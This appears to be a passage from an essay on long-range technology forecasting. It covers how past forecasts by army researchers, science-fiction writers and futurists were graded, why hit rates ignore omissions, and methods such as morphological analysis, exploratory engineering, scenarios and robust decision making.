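The highest accuracy score for a large collection of forecasts comes from Kott and Perconti, two of the US Army researchers who fitted the curve for small arms. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists graded the statements, at least four for each. The average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true.

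A technology passed if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had tested and approved a complete system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally, even if soldiers were not using it widely. Graders could also give part marks. Kott and Perconti had already removed statements that were too vague, and they reworded "X is possible if research goes well" as "X will be available". When they asked only whether a forecast pointed to a promising direction for research, the score rose to 89 per cent.

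Suppose a writer in 1996 predicted a weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because it came 15 years early and their rule allows an error of about seven. Both rules are reasonable, but they measure different things. An army planning its research mainly needs to know whether something will be possible by a certain date, while an investor may lose money if the forecast is 15 years off.

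Kott and Perconti's collection also contained forecasts that contradicted each other. One forecast was that a high-power laser on a combat aircraft would destroy other aircraft, and another was that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons. Such contradictions rule out a perfect score for the collection, but they also make a score of zero very unlikely. Information technology was again the easier subject, with forecasts about sensing, communication and command averaging 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour.

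Science fiction writers did about as well as Kahn and Wiener. Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, wanted to answer sceptics who thought long-range forecasting was hopeless. He asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb spent about eight weeks collecting roughly a third of the three writers' non-fiction and searching it for predictions about technology. The table shows the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Arb counted predictions as difficult if they went beyond the trend of the time, were unusually detailed or had no trend to go on.

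| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

The hit rates leave out ambiguous predictions. If these counted as failures, Clarke's rate would fall from 47 to 40 per cent. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

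Together, the three writers got 40 per cent of their difficult predictions right, compared with 44 per cent of all their predictions. They seem to have been only slightly less accurate when they went beyond the trend, which agrees with Wise's finding about predictions of change. But the evidence is weak, because only 62 difficult predictions had a clear result, and the graders judged difficulty decades later, when they could see what had happened.

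Some correct predictions are more impressive than others. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would study documents and read passages from books on their phone screens, while Heinlein got credit for predicting that there would be no time travel. Heinlein also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it, so one of the two predictions had to be right.

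Graders disagree most about Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for predicting ever faster progress. Kurzweil has claimed an accuracy of 86 per cent, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as off by only a year or two. An article repeating this claim cited a list of his predictions on Wikipedia. The programmer Dan Luu graded that list and found 7 per cent of the predictions accurate. Other graders' results fell in between. Karnofsky reports that a 2013 assessment of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 found about as many true or weakly true as false. Among the predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. The graders did not all assess the same predictions, so differences in strictness explain only part of the gap.

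Luu cites a mistaken forecast from 2001, in which Kurzweil wrote that human lifespans were growing by "almost a half a year every year" and that within ten years they would grow by more than a year every year. People who lived through that decade could then expect to live indefinitely. But life expectancy was rising by only about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the growth was not speeding up. Kurzweil was extending a trend, as the United Nations statisticians did, but he started from too high a rate and assumed that the rate would increase.

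Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing people already famous for being right or wrong. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Several others had made predictions too vague or too distant to grade. Luu then looked for people with better records and concluded that they knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes. This seems to conflict with Wise, who found that expertise hardly mattered. But Luu chose the better forecasters from memory and admits this could have biased the comparison.

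Vague wording gives graders even more freedom. In 1964 the RAND experts predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that wide access could mean thousands, millions or billions of users, and the prediction might come true in a different decade for each. A generous grader could call it a forecast of the internet, although Evans lists the internet among the things the same experts missed.

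Even a precise score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent in Luu's grading, mainly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Kott and Perconti describe a study in which forecasters in 1981 predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen by 2011 and the other nine would not. They were right about 13, while coin tossing would have got nine right on average. Tuerkheimer and Vyse (1997) compared experts with psychics and found that neither group was accurate, but the experts did better.

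### What a hit rate leaves out

Suppose two people in 1890 write forecasts for 1940. The first makes ten predictions about faster trains, larger ships and more telephones, and eight come true. The second makes the same ten predictions and adds five more: messages sent by radio, passenger aircraft, control of the weather, cities under the sea and a cure for the common cold. Of these five, the predictions about radio and passenger aircraft come true.

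The first forecaster has a hit rate of 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent, and the second has one of 10 out of 15, or 67 per cent. The second foresaw everything the first did, as well as radio and air travel, but gets a lower score because the hit rate doesn't count omissions, such as the first forecaster's failure to mention radio.

An extra prediction raises a forecaster's expected hit rate only if it is more likely to come true than the forecaster's other predictions are on average. Someone who expects to be right 80 per cent of the time should therefore leave out any invention with less than an 80 per cent chance of appearing. In 1890 that would have meant leaving out radio, since Hertz had only just shown that radio waves existed.

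The real gradings also leave out the technologies that forecasters failed to predict. Kay says that Kahn and Wiener did not foresee computers small and cheap enough for people to own, and expected people to use terminals connected to a huge central machine. Albright's judges marked only the 100 innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list, so this omission could not lower its score, just as Wells's omissions did not lower his. Kott and Perconti admit that they did not count the technologies their forecasters missed, and write that such a failure is "just as serious" as wrongly predicting that something will appear. It can be more serious for an army, which wastes money if it prepares for a weapon nobody builds but may lose a war if it fails to expect an enemy's new one.

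To measure omissions, a grader would need a second score, which could be called coverage:

coverage = important developments predicted ÷ important developments that happened

If historians named ten important new technologies of 1890 to 1940, and the first forecaster had predicted three of them and the second five, their coverage would be 30 and 50 per cent. The second forecaster would have higher coverage but a lower hit rate. Graders would need both scores, because anyone could get full coverage by predicting everything imaginable.

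Making the list of developments is the hard part. People who have not read the forecasts should choose it, because those who have may pick whatever the forecasters happened to mention or miss. They would also have to decide in advance how closely a forecast must describe a development to count, to avoid arguing later about whether a central data store was the internet. The list should cover only what the forecasters set out to predict. Kott and Perconti left out purely naval technology, for example, so a new submarine should not count against their sources. A forecaster in 1800 had no good reason to expect radio waves, so comparing coverage among people writing at about the same time would be fairer than expecting anyone to reach 100 per cent.

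None of the gradings described here included such a score. The nearest attempt comes from medicine, where evaluators tested a British early-warning centre for new health technologies the way doctors test a diagnosis. They compared its predictions with experts' opinions, three to five years later, of each technology's importance. Only 14 per cent of the technologies the centre expected to be important became so, a lower hit rate than Heinlein's. But it identified 71 per cent of the technologies that did become important, and only about 2 per cent of those it dismissed went on to matter. The 71 per cent is uncertain, with a range from 36 to 92 per cent, because few of the technologies became important. Even this method needs a list of technologies to check, and if the list comes from the centre's own files, it omits any treatment the centre had never heard of.

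## How can speculation be kept broad without becoming empty?

A forecaster who wants a high hit rate has little reason to speculate widely. People who make plans have more reason, because a development that nobody considered can ruin a plan. The argument for considering many kinds of future goes like this:

1. Over a long horizon, at least one of the trends in a picture of the world will probably break.
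2. Nobody can say in advance which one, or what will replace it.
3. So any single detailed picture of the distant future is probably wrong in kind, and not only in degree.
4. A plan that works only if the picture is right is therefore fragile.
5. So people who plan for the distant future should consider several pictures that differ in kind.

### Testing the argument

In a forecast of the whole world, it is fairly safe to assume that some trend will break. That assumption is not safe for a single quantity, because any one trend will probably go fifty years without a very large jump, so someone who only wants to know the price of copper in 2040 doesn't need to consider ten different futures.

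The claim that nobody can say which trend will break is too strong. Crookes foresaw radio, and a forecaster in 1910 could have seen that aeroplanes would overtake ships. Popper and MacIntyre showed at most that nobody can know the full content of a discovery in advance. The claim about trends is much more plausible over two centuries than over twenty years, because inventions take a long time to reach the market. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), a history of the sociologist William Ogburn's work, reports a 1933 estimate by Ogburn and S. C. Gilfillan that the median invention took 33 years from its origin to being ready for sale, though the time varied from two years to several hundred. If that is still roughly right, many of the inventions people will buy in twenty years already exist in some form, and a careful observer could find them, but few of those that will matter in two hundred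 years exist yet.

The step from a likely break to a picture that is wrong in kind depends on how much detail the picture contains. If it has ten independent details and each is 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is

0.9¹⁰ = about 35 per cent

If a forecast contains twenty independent details, each 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 12 per cent. But when one detail is wrong, the others can still be right. Wells thought submarines would suffocate their crews, yet he correctly predicted that cities would spread across whole regions. A planner therefore has to ask which details the plan depends on.

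A short or easily reversed plan can also be safe without any speculation. Someone lending money to a turnpike trust in 1820 could ignore railways if the loan was for five years, but not if it was for fifty. Considering more futures takes time and preparing for them costs money, so broad speculation is most worthwhile when a decision will last for decades and is hard to undo.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) write in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* that the failures of long-range prediction have discouraged policymakers from looking more than a few months or years ahead. A government that looks no further ahead still affects the distant future whenever it builds a dam or a city, but it does so without thinking about that future.

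### Why a short list looks complete

Even people who accept the argument may consider too few futures, because they tend to forget what a list leaves out. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published in 1978. They showed people a fault tree, in this case a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. The full version had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh labelled "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch.

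The 93 people who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". Other groups saw trees with three branches missing. The causes on those branches belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have grown by the amount the first group had attributed to them, but it grew by much less.

| Who | Branches removed | Share "other" should have had | Share it got |
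|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61% | 23% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

People gave most of the missing share to the causes that were still listed. The first group of students blamed the battery for 43 per cent of failures, compared with 26 per cent among people who saw the full tree. The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average and must have known that cars have ignition systems, but they still gave "other" only half of the 44 per cent it should have had, based on the estimates of 13 other mechanics who saw the full tree. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that cars were less likely to fail to start.

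The participants may have been less careless than these numbers suggest. The instructions described the listed causes as "major deficiencies", so participants could reasonably have assumed that any missing cause was minor. Some may also have counted a faulty starter as a battery problem. But later work has also found the effect. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

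A list of possible futures has the same weakness in a worse form, because it may omit things that nobody has thought of. The missing causes in the experiment were ordinary parts of a car, which participants could have remembered if they had tried. A reader who sees four scenarios for 2100 will probably divide nearly all their belief among those four.

In the experiment, the participants' figures for "other" were too low by a factor of 2.1 to 3.3. As a rough correction, a forecaster who first guesses a 10 per cent chance of something unlisted might therefore try 20 or 30 per cent and see whether it still seems too high. Nobody has shown that the same multiplier applies to forecasts about the next century, so it is only a reason to reconsider the first guess.

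A longer list can mislead people in the opposite direction. Slovic and colleagues point out that merely discussing an unlikely danger makes it easier to imagine and so seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Their example is recombinant DNA research, in which biologists join genetic material from different organisms. Leading researchers openly discussed some hypothetical risks and soon regretted it, because the most frightening stories got the most publicity. So a forecaster needs to both add possibilities and say how likely each one is.

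### Five ways to widen a list

The simplest method is functional forecasting, in which the forecaster names the task rather than the device that will do it. Gilfillan (1937) discussed this in *The prediction of inventions*, written for a United States government report on coming technologies. According to *Innovation Without the Word*, he and Ogburn had noticed that inventions serving the same function tend to come in clusters, because demand leads inventors to work on the same problems. Gilfillan called different ways of doing the same job "equivalent inventions". Even if each is unlikely to succeed, one of them may well do so, just as a jump is likely somewhere among dozens of trends.

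Suppose a forecaster in the 1930s wanted to know whether aircraft would ever land safely in fog, and could think of four methods, each with a 30 per cent chance of working. If the methods were independent, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, so the forecaster could reasonably predict safe landings but not any particular device. More than one method did work. During the Second World War, Britain burned petrol beside runways to clear the fog, and pilots later relied on radio beams. The calculation fails if all the methods depend on the same missing thing, as many forecasts of the 1950s depended on very cheap energy.

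Gilfillan's own later list shows how easy it is to slip from predicting a function to predicting a device. In *Invention and the Patent System*, Gilfillan (1964) complained that nobody properly supported the development of basic inventions such as a typewriter that responds to the voice, a machine that reads print, and a newspaper that arrives by radio and prints itself at home. Computers now take dictation and read print. They also deliver the news electronically, as Gilfillan expected people would want, but most people read it on a screen instead of the paper he assumed they would prefer.

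Morphological analysis, a method developed by the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky, widens a list of possibilities by combining known parts. The forecaster splits a problem into features, lists the options for each, and considers every combination, crossing out only those that contradict themselves. A forecaster in 1800 could have listed four things that hold up a vehicle (road, rails, water and air) and three that move it (muscle, wind and steam). All seven were already in use somewhere, and they make 12 combinations, including the steam railway and the steam-powered aircraft. The French engineer Henri Giffard flew a steam airship in 1852.

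The engineer K. Eric Drexler's method, exploratory engineering, starts from physical law. The forecaster designs something that nobody can build yet and uses established physics to check whether it could work, leaving generous margins for error. An early example is the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who published a study of space rockets in 1903. The rule he relied on is

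gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass without fuel)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Hydrogen burning in oxygen, which Tsiolkovsky proposed as a fuel, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. Getting into orbit takes a gain of about 9.4, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. The rocket must therefore weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as it does empty, so 88 per cent of it has to be fuel. That is difficult but possible, and it becomes easier if the rocket drops its empty tanks on the way. So a reader of 1903 could have known that spaceflight was possible 54 years before the first satellite. The calculation could not tell the reader when it would happen or who would pay. The method also cannot find anything that depends on unknown physics, as radio did in 1800.

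Scenarios are internally consistent stories about several different futures. Rejeski and Olson, in *Has Futurism Failed?*, trace them to Herman Kahn's work at RAND, where he used them to confront military planners with the possible results of their decisions. A group at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell took up the method in the late 1960s. Its scenarios included interruptions to Middle Eastern oil supplies, and the company found other sources before the embargo of 1973–74. Rejeski and Olson add that persuading Shell's executives to take the exercise seriously was harder than writing the stories. The case is encouraging, but it is one remembered success, and nobody has counted the companies that wrote scenarios and gained nothing.

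Counting how many scenarios came true is an unfair test of the method, because if a company writes three scenarios that exclude one another, at most one can happen. A better test would be whether the scenarios helped the company make better decisions, but that is much harder to find out.

Good storytelling can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability because the invasion made the break easier to imagine, even though two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone.

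### Choosing a plan without choosing a future

Robust decision making, the fifth method, uses many futures to test a plan. People propose a plan that might do well in many futures, and a computer searches for futures in which it does badly. People then change the plan and try again. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) contrast this with the usual approach, which starts from a best estimate of the future. Lempert and Popper trace the method to research at RAND in the early 1990s on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies.

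Planners often compare plans by regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the cheapest plan in the same future. Suppose a city has to decide how to connect its homes to a communications network. The following costs are invented and are in millions of pounds.

| Plan | Today's cable stays in use | A new kind of cable replaces it | Nobody needs cables | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
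| Bury today's cable directly | 10 | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Bury pipes with the cable inside | 11 | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| Wait | 18 | 18 | 7 | 8 |

If the city were sure that today's cable would last, it would bury the cable directly. The pipes are the cheapest plan in only one of the three futures, but in the other two they cost at most £4 million more than the best choice, because workers can pull a new cable through without digging up the road. The city can choose the pipes without deciding which future is most likely.

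A robust plan often includes a rule for changing course. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost. A government might do this by capping the number of pollution permits but selling extra ones if their price rises above a fixed level. It would then not need to know in advance how expensive cleaner technology will be.

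Lempert (2015) aptly describes the aim of robust decision making as using computers to provide a "prosthesis for the imagination", but the computer can vary only what someone has put into its model. A model of coach traffic in 1820 could have produced a million futures with different tolls, horses and roads, and none would have contained a railway. Robust decision making helps people cope with futures they have thought of, so they still need one of the other methods to think of others.

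### How will people send messages in 200 years?

Morphological analysis and exploratory engineering are quite different ways to keep speculation broad without making it empty. In morphological analysis, for example, we can split sending a message into four features with three options each.

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| What the message contains | Words; sounds and pictures; recorded nerve signals |
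| Who composes it | A person; a person with a machine's help; a machine |
| What carries it | Light or radio waves; an object that someone delivers; particles that pass through rock |
| What receives it | Eyes and ears; nerves, through a direct link; a machine |

This gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Nine send raw nerve signals to someone's eyes and ears, which cannot receive such signals, so 72 are left. One is a letter in 1800 (words, a person, an object, eyes), and another is the wax-cylinder letter that French artists drew around 1900.

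Some of the stranger combinations deserve a closer look. In 2012 physicists in the United States used a beam of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, to send the word "neutrino" through 240 metres of rock. The link carried about one bit every ten seconds, so a small picture of a million bits would have taken nearly four months. This option should not be ruled out just because it is slow now. The handgonne, an early handheld gun, was a much worse weapon than the longbow in 1350, but guns eventually replaced bows in war.

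In nine other combinations, a machine composes the message and a machine receives it. Computers already exchange many messages that no person reads. A forecaster has to decide whether these count as messages that people send, and by 2226 that question may be harder to answer than which technology carries the messages.

The table can only combine options its author listed. Someone filling it in around 1800 could have listed riders, ships, pigeons, towers with movable arms and perhaps electric wires, but not radio waves. We can mark this gap by adding "something else" to every row, which gives 4⁴ = 256 combinations, 175 of them with at least one unlisted option. This count shows how much a table that looks complete can leave out, but the chance of a surprise isn't 175 in 256, because the combinations are not equally likely.

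Exploratory engineering can tell us what any device would have to obey. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. The farthest point on Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away over the surface, so a message there takes at least

20,000 ÷ 300,000 = about 0.067 seconds

Light in an ordinary glass fibre travels about a third slower than in a vacuum and takes 0.1 seconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth. A neutrino beam sent straight through the planet would take only 0.042 seconds. Few people would pay to save so little time, except perhaps financial traders.

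Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a message takes between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. Unless physicists are wrong about the speed of light, anyone living on Mars in 2226 will be unable to have an ordinary conversation with someone on Earth. They will have to write or record a complete message and wait for the answer, as people did with letters.

The amount of information is much less of a problem. A video recording of everything a person sees and hears in 80 years, at 10 million bits a second, would come to about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ bits. Researchers in Japan have sent more than 10¹⁵ bits a second through a single experimental fibre. At that rate, the whole recording would take about 25 seconds to send. Known technology therefore allows such a transfer, though people may not want to send or watch the recording.

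Together, the two methods suggest that the carrier of messages is the feature least likely to change. In 1826 a new carrier could make messages thousands of times faster, and within decades one did. Light already travels as fast as anything can, so a new carrier could improve on it only by being cheaper, more private or able to reach new places. There is more room for change in who composes messages and how people receive them. This forecast is more useful than "messages will be different" because it is specific enough to turn out right or wrong.

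People may also keep using old methods alongside new ones. *What we got wrong*, in which the European Union's security research institute (EUISS) reviews failed predictions, cites a German newspaper editor's 1913 rule that new media join old ones instead of replacing them. The rule fits books and radio, but not the telegram, which has almost disappeared.

### Can a broad forecast ever be wrong?

A forecaster who lists enough possibilities can claim success whatever happens. EUISS gives the example of a 2012 European Union report that predicted people would feel empowered as part of a global human community, which nobody could ever check.

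Hines, in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, admits that futurists like himself often avoid questions about accuracy. When a client asks how their forecasts turned out, they first explain that the aim is to understand a range of possibilities, not to be right. Hines did grade 107 forecasts for 2025 from a book he had helped write in 1997, but their wording left him a lot of freedom in how to grade them. One forecast was that energy use per person in advanced countries would fall to 66 per cent of its 1990 level. Writing in 2009, Hines said that this would not happen if present trends continued, but he still marked it "on track". He passed another forecast because it specified only "more-refined" control of plants and animals.

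Stating probabilities answers much of this objection. A forecaster can also be broad about one thing and exact about another. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Academies, 2010) lists an invention's timing, performance and rate of spread among the things technology forecasters predict, and someone can predict when a function will become available without naming the device. The next table applies this approach to the question of what will carry most messages between people more than 100 kilometres apart in 2226. The numbers are only illustrations.

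| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Light or radio waves | 80% |
| Objects that someone delivers | 1% |
| Particles that pass through rock | 1% |
| People no longer send anything we would call a message | 3% |
| Something not on this list | 15% |

The last row makes the forecaster's openness something that others can grade. One way to do this is to give a penalty that depends on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened:

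penalty = −log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

Suppose a narrow forecaster gives unlisted outcomes a 1 per cent chance on every question, a broad one gives them 15 per cent, and we score only whether the outcome was on the list, using a logarithmic penalty measured in bits. If unlisted outcomes happen 15 per cent of the time, the broad forecaster's average penalty is 0.61 and the narrow one's is 1.01. If they happen only 1 per cent of the time, the broad forecaster's average penalty is 0.26 and the narrow one's is 0.08. This rule therefore penalises forecasters for being too open as well as too closed.

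Nobody alive today can score a forecast for 2226. The best available substitute, though imperfect, is to score the same people on similar questions about the next ten or twenty years. The scores could at least show whether forecasters usually leave too little room for possibilities they haven't listed. They probably do, because people are generally overconfident. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and how confident they were. When people gave odds of 1,000 to 1 that they were right, they were correct only 81 per cent of the time. A forecaster who is 99 per cent sure that a list of possibilities is complete is claiming a degree of certainty that people can seldom justify even about familiar facts.

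### Idle ideas and favourite cures

Another objection is that a broad forecaster has to take every idea equally seriously. Someone who treated Glanvill's predictions of 1661 this way would have learned nothing from them, since they included both instant messages and wings sold in shops. Clarke spent much of his career attacking closed minds, but he conceded that a completely open mind would be empty.

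A forecaster can list an idea without thinking it likely, but the probabilities given to rival ideas cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. Someone who gives each of forty exotic message carriers a 3 per cent chance of becoming the main one has assigned 120 per cent and must lower some of the estimates. Known physics can help decide which ones. A device with a working prototype deserves a higher probability than one that exists only as a calculation, and both deserve more than one that would need a new law of nature. By this standard, a neutrino link ranks above telepathy, although both would carry messages through rock. The ranking will sometimes underrate an idea like radio before Maxwell, which is one reason to reserve some probability for unlisted ideas.

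Breadth can also become an excuse for believing that a favourite technology will solve everything. Someone may correctly argue that nobody can rule out a cheap new source of energy, and then plan as if it were coming. Rejeski and Olson report that by the 1980s, critics of futurism were complaining about predictions that suited their authors' existing political views.

Speculation is too narrow if it considers only good surprises. Unknown inventions could rescue a plan, but unknown obstacles could also ruin it, and the favourite technology might arrive late. For example, by 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air had fallen far short of what forecasters expected two years earlier. A government that had delayed cutting emissions because it counted on those machines would have been in trouble. A simple check is to ask what the plan's supporters would do if the technology never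 came. If they have no answer, they are relying on one future, even if they discuss many others.

### Signs to watch for

A forecaster can also say in advance what evidence would change the forecast. This matters more when the forecast is broad, because nobody can prepare fully for every future on a long list. Rejeski and Olson think that rehearsing for possible events helped Shell's executives recognise early signs of them. Ogburn believed that the delay between an invention and its full use usually leaves time to study and plan.

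A useful sign is one that people can measure, and that is much more likely to appear if the development is really coming. The rule for updating a forecast is

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the sign is if the development is coming

In the table above, neutrinos and similar particles have a 1 per cent chance of carrying most messages in 2226, or odds of 1 to 99. A forecaster might watch for a link that sends 1,000 bits through 1,000 kilometres of rock in a minute, about 170 times the rate of the 2012 experiment. If such a link is 20 times likelier in a future where these particles carry most messages than in one where they don't, seeing it would raise the odds to 20 to 99, or about 17 per cent. That future would still be unlikely, but it would be worth a closer look. If the rate had hardly improved by 2100, the forecaster should lower the 1 per cent instead.

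The forecaster should write down the sign and the number before looking, since almost any event can seem significant afterwards. The sign should concern the rival technology and not only the products already on sale, since extra facts about existing products did not improve M'Hamdi and Jeong's forecasts.

A warning also needs to state what will happen if nobody acts on it, because people may act and prevent the harm. Before 2000, many people predicted that computers would fail when the year changed, because older programs stored only its last two digits. Very little went wrong. Rejeski and Olson treat this as a famous prediction that did not come true, but EUISS counts it as a successful warning, because technicians fixed the programs in time. If the original predictions were only that computers would fail, they cannot settle which view is right. People could have tested a forecast such as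 "if nobody repairs these programs, at least a tenth of them will fail" by running a few unrepaired programs with the date set forward.
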